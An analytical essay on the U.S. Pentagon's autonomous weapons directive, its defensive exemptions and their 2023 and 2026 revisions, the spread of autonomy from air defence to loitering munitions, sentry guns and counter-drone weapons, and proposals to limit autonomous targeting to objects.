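Suppose the Navy develops an automatic gun with an operator who can stop it. If the gun sits on a crewed frigate and shoots at incoming missiles, both the 2012 and 2023 versions of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons exempt it from senior review. If the Navy puts the gun on an uncrewed boat nearby, only the 2012 version requires review, whether the gun helps defend the frigate or protects only the boat. If the Navy wants the gun to select swimmers as targets, both versions require review.

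The clause on uncrewed vehicles departs furthest from the original reasoning. The 2012 exemption was meant to protect people from attacks that left no time to think. Under the 2023 clause, a gun on an uncrewed boat could fire on its own at a patrol boat with six sailors aboard. A patrol boat approaching at 15 m/s from 9 km away would take ten minutes to arrive, so an operator would have time to approve the shot, and nobody would be aboard the defended boat. Scharre notes that this clause lacks the limit to time-critical and saturation attacks, but does not explain why.

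Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". If an uncrewed vehicle is deep in enemy territory, its owner could describe almost any shot as defence. Kallenborn's example is a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon. It could fight a formation of tanks without having needed senior approval, as long as it did not target people. An operator would still have to supervise the robot, and its use would have to comply with the law of war. But neither those conditions nor the clause requires the defence to be local, so the exemption could cover a robot advancing into enemy territory.

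### If the network fails

Scharre reads the 2012 version as requiring people to be near the weapon so that they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The networked clause removes that safeguard by allowing a battery to defend a base from a distance, with its operator somewhere else. The directive still calls this "local defense" but does not define "local".

Breaking Defense interprets the change as allowing a weapon to keep firing after its link to the operator fails, even if nobody is on site. That could save lives if an enemy jams the network before a missile attack, but it could also leave nobody able to stop a mistake like those of 2003.

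The text partly supports a stricter reading. The Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can stop an engagement, including after a system failure, and it lists degraded communications among the causes of failure. A weapon that kept choosing targets while its only operator was cut off would arguably not fit that definition, so it would not be exempt. But the exemption does not explicitly require designers to make the weapon stop when the link fails.

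The 2012 version barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets by themselves if they lost communications. The 2023 version drops that rule. A weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing contact would now count as having an autonomous mode, so it would need senior review unless another exemption applied. The clause on defending uncrewed vehicles might exempt it, depending on what "operator-supervised" means.

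### Does "materiel" exclude a piloted aircraft?

The term "materiel" almost certainly doesn't exclude aircraft with pilots on board. The directive leaves the definition to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, and Scharre's examples include aircraft and vehicles. Neither he nor the directive distinguishes between an empty aircraft and one with a pilot.

Under the 2012 wording, a lawyer had a weak argument that selecting a piloted aircraft as a target means selecting its pilot. It was weak because Patriot and Aegis were built to engage aircraft and the exemption was meant for such systems. The change to "materiel" makes it weaker. Aircrews lost little practical protection, but the change removed the phrase an official could have cited when asking whether anyone was aboard.

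The exemption would therefore have applied to Patriot's automatic mode even if the computer had correctly labelled the British Tornado as an aircraft. Patriot crews must now fire manually at aircraft, but that rule comes from the Army, whose leaders can change it without amending the directive. To protect aircrews in the directive itself, the Pentagon would have to limit the exemption to uninhabited targets or require an operator to approve any target that might have people aboard.

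### What an exempt weapon still needs

An exempt weapon skips the senior review but must still pass tests, legal review and the ordinary approval process for new weapons. Its operators need training, and rules of engagement determine when they may use it. Since 2023 the Pentagon's procurement rules have also had to require officials to document why a weapon is exempt, both before development and before it enters service. Scharre likens this to a box officials have to tick, which makes it less likely that a weapon will miss review because nobody asked whether it needed one.

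The exemption also limits how commanders use weapons they already have. In both versions, they need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside the exempt categories. A crew could not lawfully reset a gun to target soldiers just because it had been exempt as a defence against missiles.

Exempt weapons miss one check that is relevant to air defence's record. Since 2023, senior reviewers have had to verify that a weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets", meaning people and things it is not supposed to hit. That requirement appears only in the section on senior review. Developers of exempt weapons have a more general duty to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. This duty covers unintended engagements like the Patriot and Aegis shootdowns, but the three senior reviewers, who come from outside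 the programme, do not have to check whether developers have fulfilled it.

Such a review might have caught some of the faults found after 2003, because it examines whether operators understand the system and whether the displays give clear feedback. It would have been less likely to catch the power failure on the Tornado or the faults that built up on the *Gettysburg* during its deployment. The directive calls for monitoring after a weapon enters service, but the officials repeat their review only if the weapon or its use changes substantially.

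### Wider permission or routine update?

At the January 2023 briefing, Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. He attributed its timing to a Pentagon rule that officials must renew, update or cancel directives every ten years. Horowitz was presenting his own office's work and had reason to play down the changes, but Scharre's commentary supports him on targets, since the list of exempt targets excluded people in both 2012 and 2023.

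Parts of the revision were also stricter. Developers must seek approval again if they substantially change an approved weapon's algorithms, mission or targets. The new definition of a target group excludes general classes of target, which makes it harder for developers to avoid review by calling a weapon semi-autonomous.

The permission clearly grew, though, in where the weapons may be used and what they may defend. Scharre writes that the networked clause "expands the set of supervised autonomous weapons that are permitted". Human Rights Watch complains that the directive distinguishes between targeting people and targeting equipment mainly by "loosening rules for the latter", but concedes that an exception for defence against fast or massed attacks may be legitimate. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedures would themselves encourage commanders and project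 managers to go ahead with autonomous weapons.

The 2023 revision therefore loosened the written rules to a limited extent. It allowed exempt weapons to be used in more places and to defend more things, but did not make it easier to target people. The practical effect is hard to judge because the Pentagon does not publish a list of the weapons it has exempted.

### A British comparison

Other governments have different policies. The Cove, a professional development site of the Australian Army, lists three among Australia's coalition partners, including the American one. In its 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, Britain's Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and regards weapons without it as unacceptable.

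The British statement sounds firmer than the American policy because it declares some weapons unacceptable instead of sending them for review. But its term "context-appropriate" is as flexible as the American "appropriate". It accepts that people may exercise control by setting a weapon's limits in advance, so it could allow an automatic gun on a frigate. Outsiders can check more in the American text because it names the officials who decide and the uses that are exempt from their review.

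### The update due in September 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force, though officials may have finished an update without releasing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive matters, which could contain rules the public will not see.

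The memorandum does not mention the defensive exemption or address whether weapons may select people as targets. It directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to ensure that their systems are reliable and controllable. Officials could therefore cite it to argue either for shortening the senior review or for keeping it.

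A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He also raised a risk that accident inquiries rarely consider, that an enemy might deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied soldiers or local civilians so that the host country would restrict American bases or flights. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, though a panel's approval does not make them law.

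CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the revision will matter only if it updates the definition of "autonomous weapon system". Just Security gives an example of the difficulty with the definition. An operator sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has scattered. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the operator selected.

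If the Pentagon decided that scattered targets were a group, the swarm would remain semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, unlike the one for defensive autonomy, is not limited to materiel. A loose definition of a group could therefore let a weapon search, without senior approval, for scattered soldiers whom an operator had selected earlier, even if the defensive exemption still covered only materiel.

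### Delay as a "risk of inaction"

Drones have meanwhile created pressure to shorten the ordinary approvals that exempt weapons still need. After a surge in unauthorised flights over American bases, Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 to speed up the purchase and use of counter-drone weapons. According to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, the memo requires officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks, cut the time for approving tested software from months to days or weeks, and look for faster ways to approve the use of radio frequencies. A task force called JIATF-401 will collect hazard assessments and proven safety measures for use in every weapon safety review.

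A corrected version of the Pentagon's counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, tells officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the corrections mostly concern legal reviews. Completed reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel. The new version also drops a line about that deputy helping to coordinate reviews before equipment enters service.

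Neither article mentions Directive 3000.09, and much counter-drone equipment, such as a hand-held jammer, is not an autonomous weapon. But an automatic gun that protects a base from drones fits the exemption closely, because it attacks equipment, an operator can supervise it, and drones may come in swarms. Such a gun needs no senior review, so its main checks are the safety, software and legal approvals that the memo is meant to speed up.

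Hegseth reasonably counts delay as a risk. The *Stark* lost 37 sailors while its gun was on stand-by, and a base that waits months for paperwork may be just as exposed. Shared hazard assessments could make reviews both faster and better, since the Army and the Navy both failed to tell crews about faults that others had already found. But the memo treats a refusal like a delay. An official who turns down a gun because its software mistakes light aircraft for drones would have to record a risk of inaction. Vincent reports no matching duty to record the risk of approving a weapon too soon.

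## Has the permission spread beyond air defence?

American policy still limits the defensive exemption to weapons that attack equipment. But armed forces also follow unwritten habits, and Bode and Watts think that through decades of routine air defence, governments have come to accept, without open debate, operators who do little more than watch a screen. If governments carried that habit over to other weapons, air defence could have made it easier to accept machines that hunt vehicles or soldiers.

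### An unwritten standard

Bode and Huelss (2018) argued in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* that international standards grow out of what armed forces do, as well as what governments say in negotiations, which scholars have tended to study. They added that standards formed in practice often contradict more basic principles. In *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, Bode (2023) traces this process to how weapons are designed, how crews are trained and how the weapons are used each day. Crews repeat a routine until a small human role seems normal and proper.

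Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, adds that nobody intended this result. She extends the argument to software that recommends targets and to loitering munitions, small uncrewed aircraft that circle an area and then crash into a target.

For air defence, Bode and Watts chose 28 systems: 11 close-in weapons, 11 that defend a wider area and six that intercept ballistic missiles. The systems came from the leading developers of military autonomy and dated from the 1970s to the present. Bode and Watts deliberately included some that campaigners considered harmless and some that had shot down airliners. For each system, they looked for upgrades that had reduced the operator's role. They also recorded two proxies for human control, the time from detection to firing in automatic mode and the number of targets the system can handle at once. The Russian S-400, for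 instance, reportedly needs nine or ten seconds and can engage 36 targets. They then studied five shootdowns in detail to see what operators could and could not do.

Both stand-ins measure what a system can do rather than how crews use it. A system that can fire in six seconds may spend its whole service in manual mode, and Bode and Watts acknowledge that outsiders rarely know the rules of engagement. The shootdowns reveal more about crews, but they are all failures. Bode says in the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* that such crises often made people more willing to talk and publish. Researchers therefore know more about crews involved in failures than about other crews.

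For air defence to have lowered the standard for other weapons, four things have to be true:

1. Automation reduced what operators actually do.
2. Governments knew this and accepted it.
3. They came to accept it in weapons generally, and not just against missiles.
4. That attitude affected which other weapons they built, approved or defended in negotiations.

The Patriot reviews are good evidence that the operators' work shrank, but it is harder to show that this smaller role was accepted. Bode and Watts note that governments kept adding automation after the accidents and made only tactical changes to how crews worked. But some of those changes were considerable. The US Army now requires manual fire at aircraft and has introduced a setting in which crews must approve each engagement. This looks more like the Army raising a standard it had found too low than accepting a smaller role for operators.

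Bode's theory is also hard to test against what diplomats say. She finds that participants in the UN talks on autonomous weapons ignored existing systems, distanced themselves from them or spoke of them with approval, and she treats all three as ways existing practice interacted with the public debate. Almost anything a delegate does, short of criticising the systems, therefore fits the theory. Weapons outside air defence are a better test, because we can ask what they attack and why their designers automated them.

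### What the other weapons look for

The table compares weapons that people often cite as evidence that the permission has spread beyond air defence. "Autonomous use" means the weapon itself selected and attacked the target.

| Weapon | Accepts as a target | Where and how long it searches | People in or beside the target | Evidence of autonomous use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Radar transmitters | Hundreds of kilometres, for hours | Often a radar crew | Built for it; use in combat unclear |
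| Later loitering munitions | Radars, vehicles, troops | From 5 km and 15 minutes to 200 km and 9 hours | Usually | Weak; most makers say a person approves |
| Kargu-2 | Vehicles, troops and equipment | 10 km, 30 minutes | Usually | One disputed UN paragraph |
| V2U | Ground targets that its software picks out | Uncertain | Probably | Ukrainian analysis of captured drones |
| Border sentry guns | People | A fixed strip a few kilometres deep, continuously | The target is a person | No confirmed case |
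| Counter-drone guns | Drones | A few kilometres around a fixed or vehicle-mounted gun | Nobody aboard; people may be below | Plausible; mostly makers' accounts |
| Interceptor drones | Drones | Usually minutes, over several kilometres or more | Nobody aboard; people may be below | Mostly for the last part of the flight |

*Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains why PAX is less worried about traditional air defence than about most of these weapons. The user knows roughly where the weapon will apply force, is close enough to notice changes and switch it off, and has set it to look for a simple target, such as a shell in the sky.

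A larger search area makes all of this harder. A Phalanx that reaches 1.6 km covers about 8 square kilometres. The Kargu-2, with a range of 10 km, could cover 314 square kilometres, and the longest-ranged of the anti-personnel munitions that Bode examined, at 50 km, could cover about 7,900. These are upper limits, since an operator can confine the search to a small part of the circle. Area isn't the only factor, though. An S-400 with a 250 km reach covers more than any of them, but most of what moves in the sky has a flight plan or a transponder, while lorries, tractors and people on foot have neither.

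A Kargu-2 can stay up for half an hour. In that time, a bus travelling at 40 km/h covers 20 km, twice the drone's range, so a bus now in the area could have been well outside it when the operator last checked for civilians.

### Harpy and the loitering munitions that followed

Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy in the 1980s to destroy enemy radars. Scharre writes in *Army of None* that it can fly for over two and a half hours and cover about 500 km. It searches for radar emissions that match its stored list and dives at the source. It has no camera, so if the radar switches off, the Harpy breaks off the attack and resumes circling. The operator launches it without knowing which radar, if any, it will hit.

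The Harpy extended autonomy from defence to attack only a few years after Phalanx, but its designers left out the operator for a different reason. A ship's gun is automated because the crew has only seconds to react to a missile. A Harpy may have hours, and automation lets it wait for an enemy crew to turn on a radar at a moment nobody can predict. It targets equipment, although there are often people in the radar's cabin or nearby. According to *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), it is unclear whether anyone has fielded the Harpy in its autonomous mode.

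The same company's later Harop weighs 135 kg and can fly for nine hours. It also homes in on radars, but it adds cameras, which let it attack many more kinds of target, and an operator, who picks the target on a video screen and can call off the attack. Azerbaijan used the Harop against Armenian forces in 2016, when one reportedly hit a bus carrying volunteers and killed seven people. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan is thought to have flown old biplanes by remote control as bait, so that Armenian air defences would switch on their radars and the Harops could home in on them.

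Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 countries had acquired. The early ones were large and built to attack radars. Since the early 2010s manufacturers have favoured smaller models for infantry and special forces, and 14 of the 24 can carry a fragmentation warhead meant for use against people. Several makers advertise theirs for use in cities. Bode and Watts rightly see this as a widening of targets.

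It is much less clear that autonomy widened along with the targets. Manufacturers advertise most of the 24 munitions as needing an operator to approve the target, and most reportedly let the operator abort an attack. Bode and Watts conclude that direct human control of each attack is a "widely accepted principle" for these weapons. The Harpy, which hunts by itself, accepts only radars as targets, while the Harop, which can attack vehicles and people, normally has an operator choosing the target. If air defence had made governments indifferent to human approval, manufacturers would have had little reason to offer it on later weapons.

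Bode replies that approval may be nominal, since an operator under fire may trust whatever the software highlights. At least eight of the munitions appear to have software that recognises targets or objects. She also expects that armies with a dormant autonomous mode will eventually use it. An official at AeroVironment, which makes the American Switchblade, has said the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". These fears about the future are reasonable, but they aren't evidence of what crews do now. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, told a House of Lords committee in 2023 that open sources generally cannot establish an operator's role in a strike.

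### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon attacked people comes from Libya's civil war. *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) introduced a UN report of more than 500 pages, which makes the claim in one paragraph. In March 2020, forces of the UN-backed government were driving troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar away from Tripoli. The paragraph describes attacks on Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops, and names the Kargu-2, a 7 kg Turkish drone with four rotors.

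The panel's wording, which the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces as a case for teaching the law of war, is ambiguous. The panel attributes the attacks to remotely piloted combat drones "or" to autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, so the remotely piloted drones may have made all of them. It says the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without requiring a data link to an operator, which could describe either a weapon that searches for its own targets or one that flies to coordinates a person entered. The phrase "fire, forget and find" suggests a search, but the panel does not explicitly say that a Kargu-2 attacked in autonomous mode. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) noted that the panel also does not say whether one killed anybody.

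The panel was also poorly placed to find out. According to Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, the war and the pandemic kept the experts mostly away from the scene, and they relied on testimony and social media. A witness or a photograph of wreckage can show that a drone was there, but showing that nobody was controlling it would take something like its flight log or a recording of its radio traffic.

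The manufacturer, STM, denied the claim, saying that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. The denial is weak evidence, since STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" before the UN report. While denying the claim, its chief executive also said that the software can tell humans, animals and vehicles apart. Bode and Watts think that STM changed its description of the drone but left the drone itself much the same.

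An autonomous attack in Libya is therefore possible but unproven. If it happened, it broke the machine-only rule, because the targets included fighters and crewed vehicles. Nothing in the published account connects it to permissions for air defence. STM's retreat, which included rewriting its brochures, suggests the company thought its customers still cared about human control.

### V2U, jamming and cost

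The evidence from Ukraine is more recent and somewhat stronger. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described the V2U, a Russian attack drone, and said its main feature was the ability to search for and select targets with AI. Captured examples contained a Chinese minicomputer with a processing module from the American company Nvidia. The drone appeared to navigate by comparing its camera's view with stored images of the ground, which would let it fly without satellite signals.

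Hardware like this is better evidence of what a drone could do than of what a given drone did. The agency also has a wartime interest in what the world thinks of Russian weapons. Still, a powerful image processor is an expensive part for a disposable drone that a pilot steers throughout, and the agency had actual drones to take apart, which the panel on Libya apparently did not. The V2U is the most credible case here of a weapon that hunts inhabited targets by itself. It is uncertain whether its software accepts people on foot as targets or only vehicles, and how often it attacks without any human choice.

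Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) reports that some Ukrainian loitering munitions also use force without human approval in the final stage of an attack. If a pilot has already locked the drone onto a particular lorry, it would count as semi-autonomous under American policy, because a person selected the target. If the drone arrives in an area and picks a lorry for itself, it is an autonomous weapon.

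Jamming is enough to explain this development, even without the precedent of air defence. A pilot steers a small drone by radio, and the signal often fails in the last few hundred metres, where the drone is low and close to the enemy's jammers. In an invented example, a $500 drone that hits on one flight in five costs $2,500 per hit. If $150 of homing electronics raises that to three flights in five, the cost per hit falls to about $1,080. Reducing the cost per hit is also a reason to let the drone find the target, because one pilot can then launch several.

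The technology also has separate origins. Air defence computers classify a track mainly by its speed and path, which can't distinguish a tank from a tractor. Drones that attack ground targets compare camera images with patterns learned from other images. They do this with chips and methods from the civilian computer industry.

### Guns that watch a border

Sentry guns are the closest equivalent to an air defence gun aimed at people. They stand in one place, watch a defined strip of ground and fire at whatever enters it. South Korea's Samsung Techwin developed the SGR-A1 in the 2000s for the border with North Korea, combining a machine gun with cameras and software that detects people. Israel has mounted remotely operated guns in towers along the Gaza border.

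In 2010 Samsung Techwin said the SGR-A1 could not fire automatically at people it detected, though earlier reports had credited it with an automatic mode. Israeli soldiers operate the Gaza guns from a control room. An engineer at DoDAAM, another South Korean company, told the BBC in 2015 that the first version of its Super aEgis II could fire automatically, but that all the company's customers had asked for safeguards because they feared a mistake. The company then required an operator to enter a password before the gun could shoot.

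DoDAAM's account is a seller's, but it is the most direct evidence available of what buyers wanted. They turned down a gun that would fire on people automatically, as Phalanx does on missiles. Some may have wanted only the option of automatic fire later, and a password is easy to remove. Even so, the habits of air defence should have carried over most easily to sentry guns, and there is no confirmed instance of one choosing a person and firing by itself.

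### Shooting at drones

Counter-drone guns and interceptor drones, now in use in Ukraine and the Gulf, are a form of air defence. As they spread, autonomous fire is becoming more common and is used in more places, but against the same kind of target that the permission always covered. Ukraine's Sky Sentinel is a machine-gun turret that, according to its developers, finds, follows and shoots at Russia's Shahed attack drones with very little human help. Interceptor drones fly into their targets or explode beside them. A pilot steers many of them until the target is in view. Some, such as the American Merops, can finish the interception by themselves if jamming cuts the link.

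These weapons shoot at uncrewed drones, so they fit the machine-only rule better than Patriot does. Cheap drones also come in large numbers, which makes the saturation argument strong. But a Shahed cruises at about 180 km/h, and light aircraft and helicopters also fly at that speed. Ukraine has sent up crews in propeller-driven Yak-52 training aircraft to shoot down drones. A gun that selects targets by low height and low speed would also select a Yak-52, just as a Patriot selected the Tornado. Cameras reduce that risk in good visibility. Falling bullets and wreckage still endanger people on the ground, particularly where the guns protect cities.

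Some of the hardware can also be used against both drones and people. The Australian company EOS built its Slinger counter-drone gun, which it has supplied to Ukraine, by adding drone sensors to a remote-controlled mount that was already suited to shooting at people and that it also sells for use against ground targets. Converting the gun to choose human targets on its own would take different recognition software and a new order, but hardly any new equipment. Nobody appears to have done this with the Slinger or the other counter-drone guns, but it is the most plausible way air defence could still lead to an autonomous weapon against people.

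### Direct links

The oldest link is technical. CNAS traces automated fire control to SAGE, an American air defence network of the 1950s, and to a smaller naval version. As computers shrank, similar control systems appeared in aircraft, ground vehicles and artillery. This spread is unsurprising, since air defence was an early user of computers in general. But using a computer to work out where to aim artillery does not mean permitting it to choose the target.

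One version of the Phalanx can fire at small boats, and Russia advertises the AK-630M for use against troops on shore. Both are defensive guns adapted to new targets, but no navy is known to have extended the automatic mode of either gun to people.

The best evidence for Bode and Watts comes from diplomacy. In 2020 the American delegation to the UN talks in Geneva wrote of decades of "substantial State practice" in giving weapons autonomous functions, in a statement Watts quotes. Two years earlier it had described air defences as "defensive autonomous weapon systems". The delegation has regularly argued that autonomy can make weapons more precise and that governments should not stigmatise it. Officials of a leading military power have therefore cited established practice, with air defence as a prominent example, while resisting a general prohibition.

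But the Americans did this openly. They also gave a presentation at the talks on their land-based gun for use against rockets and mortars, explaining which functions were autonomous and what the operators did. Watts recommends the presentation to Britain as a model of transparency. Although one presentation is not a debate, this openness counts somewhat against the claim that the standard changed without open discussion.

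People who want more control over autonomous weapons also draw on this history. Lord Astor, a British minister, told parliament in 2014 that in British operations a person assesses every target and authorises every release of a weapon. He named Phalanx as one of a few defensive systems, aimed at equipment, that find their own targets, but said that someone must still authorise them to fire. He treated air defence as an exception that helped to clarify the general rule. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot and the Harpy to show that autonomy in weapons is decades old, while arguing for stricter certification before the Pentagon signs contracts.

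A record of a decision would settle the matter, such as one showing that an official approved an autonomous attack drone on the grounds that Patriot already worked that way. No such record has come to light. Governments keep most of these decisions secret, so its absence is only moderate evidence against a link.

### Autonomy against people before Phalanx

The first argument against drift is that the limit has lasted more than forty years. Close-in guns have fired automatically since about 1980. Armies have since upgraded them, sold them to dozens of countries and used them in several wars, and there is still no confirmed case of a crew setting one to select people. American policy excluded people from the defensive exemption in 2012 and again in 2023. If permission to target missiles naturally led to permission to target soldiers, some sign of that should have appeared by now.

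The permission might not have spread earlier simply because the technology wasn't ready. Until recently no computer could reliably pick out a soldier, so governments gave up very little by holding back. Cheap image recognition has existed for perhaps a decade, and only that period tests whether governments will keep to the limit. On that view, the V2U is an early and discouraging result, even if air defence did not cause it.

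Weapons that attack people without a human decision are also much older than automatic air defence. An anti-personnel landmine explodes when someone steps on it, and soldiers were burying them in the American Civil War. Nobody chooses the victim, and the person who laid the mine may be miles away or dead. Many people would not call a mine an autonomous weapon, because it does not search for targets or classify them. But Bode and Watts accept that the argument about mines was already about human control.

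Most countries banned anti-personnel mines under a 1997 treaty, while automatic air defence was spreading. Governments evidently could tighten the rules for one kind of unattended weapon while relying more on another. Since 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have moved to leave the treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

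## Proposals to allow autonomy only against objects

So far the limit on targeting people rests on national policy and military habit, but several engineers, lawyers and diplomats have tried to make it a general rule. In a 2006 briefing, John Canning, an engineer at the US Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, proposed the best-known version, in which machines target machines and people target people. An armed robot could destroy an enemy's weapons without human approval, but only a human could decide to shoot at a person. Canning worried that armed robots would save little manpower if an operator had to approve every shot.

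He also hoped the rule would save lives. A robot might first use non-lethal means to drive soldiers away from their weapons, then destroy the weapons. That could work with a parked missile launcher, but critics pointed out that a rifle is also a machine. A robot could fire at the rifle, kill the soldier holding it and still comply with the rule, because the soldier's death would count as collateral damage.

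### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, asked governments in May 2021 for a more detailed set of binding rules:

- a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain;
- a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people;
- restrictions on all other autonomous weapons, including limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the scale of use.

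The ICRC suggested limiting the targets of autonomous weapons, for example to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. It also suggested using the weapons only where there are no civilians, and it wanted operators to be able to supervise them and switch them off in time. A later position paper, ICRC (2025), kept the division between weapons to prohibit and weapons to restrict.

The ICRC's basic objection is that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular target. The weapon strikes when something in its surroundings matches a generalised description, so the user cannot know in advance "who or what will be struck" (ICRC, 2026). This matters most when the targets are people. A soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded gains legal protection at once, but a sensor may not register the change.

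The limits on area and duration reinforce each other. Suppose civilian vehicles are spread evenly over the land, with *ρ* vehicles per square kilometre, and drive in random directions at speed *v*. If a weapon searches a circle of radius *r* for a time *T*, the expected number of vehicles in the circle at some point during the search is

*N* = *ρ*(π*r*² + 2*rvT*).

The first term counts the vehicles present at the start, and the second counts those that drive in later. With one vehicle per 10 square kilometres and a speed of 40 km/h, a half-hour search of a circle with a 10 km radius exposes about 71 civilian vehicles. A five-minute search of a circle with a 2 km radius exposes fewer than three. Real traffic follows roads, so these figures are only illustrative, but a commander can check three vehicles far more easily than 71.

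### Target profiles

Richard Moyes analysed these generalised descriptions in a 2019 paper for Article 36, the British group that brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate. He distinguishes between applying force to a "where and when" and applying it to a "what". A gunner who aims a shell at a farmhouse chooses a place and a time, while someone who lays a mine or switches on an automatic gun chooses a kind of target, and the weapon's sensors determine where and when force is applied.

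Moyes calls the conditions under which such a weapon fires its target profile. The invented Aegis statement about low, fast, silent tracks was a target profile, and so is the spring in a landmine. In Moyes's example, an anti-personnel mine explodes under anything heavier than 10 kg and an anti-vehicle mine under anything heavier than 150 kg. The second profile excludes most people on foot but still includes tractors and school buses.

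The things that match a profile are never exactly the things the designer had in mind. A narrow profile misses some real targets, while a crude one matches more things that nobody meant to attack, so the weapon's user has to control the surroundings more strictly. Moyes gives the example of a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. A commander who wants to destroy armoured vehicles with it cannot judge whether the attack is lawful without knowing that civilian cars match the profile too.

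Moyes proposes banning weapons that could change their own target profiles, weapons whose profiles people cannot effectively understand, and weapons that target people. Users of other weapons would have to understand them and control where, when and for how long they operate. This approach would let inspectors test a target profile before anyone uses the weapon. But the ban on targeting people would not protect pilots, because the profile describes their aircraft rather than them.

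### Different levels of control for different missions

Other proposals start from the operator's role instead of the target. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, argue that no single standard of human control can suit every weapon. Requiring a person to choose each target would rule out useful defences against rockets. Accepting control at the planning stage alone would allow a weapon to hunt unforeseen targets among civilians. They therefore adapt Noel Sharkey's five-step scale and attach conditions to each level:

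| Level | Division of work | Where they would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Anywhere; part of the default |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | Anywhere; part of the default |
| L3 | A program selects and a person approves | Known, mapped military targets, or structured settings where a person has confirmed that no civilians are present |
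| L4 | A program selects and attacks; a person can stop it | Defence of sites or vehicles with people in them |
| L5 | A program attacks without further human involvement | Nowhere |

States would have to agree on each exception to the default and write it as an "if-then" rule that specifies the mission, the place and how the weapon works. Amoroso and Tamburrini name Phalanx, Iron Dome and MANTIS, a German gun system that protects bases from rockets and mortars, as candidates for L4. They count loitering, swarming and learning during use as reasons for stricter control, because each makes a weapon harder to predict.

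The graded scheme is stricter than Canning's rule in most settings. Canning would let a Harpy circle for hours and choose a radar to attack, while the graded scheme would normally require a person to choose. But the L4 exception depends only on what the weapon defends, so as worded it could cover an automatic gun that protects a crewed base by shooting at soldiers on foot. The scheme would also need a limit on targets, at least for L4.

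L4 also relies on a human veto, which the Patriot reviews found to be weak when crews had little time or training. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly address this: they would require states to train users in the limits of autonomous targeting and to design weapons that show operators what they are about to do and why. This information is useful only if the operator has time to read it, so an L4 rule should also set a minimum time for the operator to intervene, or state that the veto is nominal against the fastest missiles.

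### "Military by nature" and "uninhabited"

Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object can be a military target because of its nature, location, purpose or use, if attacking it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank is military by nature. A bridge may become a target because of its location, and a civilian lorry because it is carrying ammunition. Limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature would remove most of the need to judge how people are using civilian objects.

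The test for an uninhabited target is simpler to state. An object passes if nobody is inside it. The table shows the results of both tests for some likely targets.

| Object | Military by nature? | Uninhabited? | Passes both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Purpose-built attack drone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crewed tank | Yes | No | No |
| Piloted fighter | Yes | No | No |
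| Lorry with a driver and ammunition | No, only by use | No | No |
| Commercial delivery drone | No | Yes | No |
| Hobby drone carrying a grenade | Disputable | Yes | Disputable |

The first test protects civilian property and the people who use it, but not tank crews or pilots. The second protects anyone inside the target, but it would allow attacks on an empty house. A treaty that required both tests would allow autonomous attacks on missiles and most military drones, which is close to what people usually imagine when they accept automatic air defence. Its drafters would have to decide how to treat converted hobby drones, since counter-drone guns are often used against them. One solution is to treat a drone as military once it is armed, though radar may not be able to detect a grenade attached to it.

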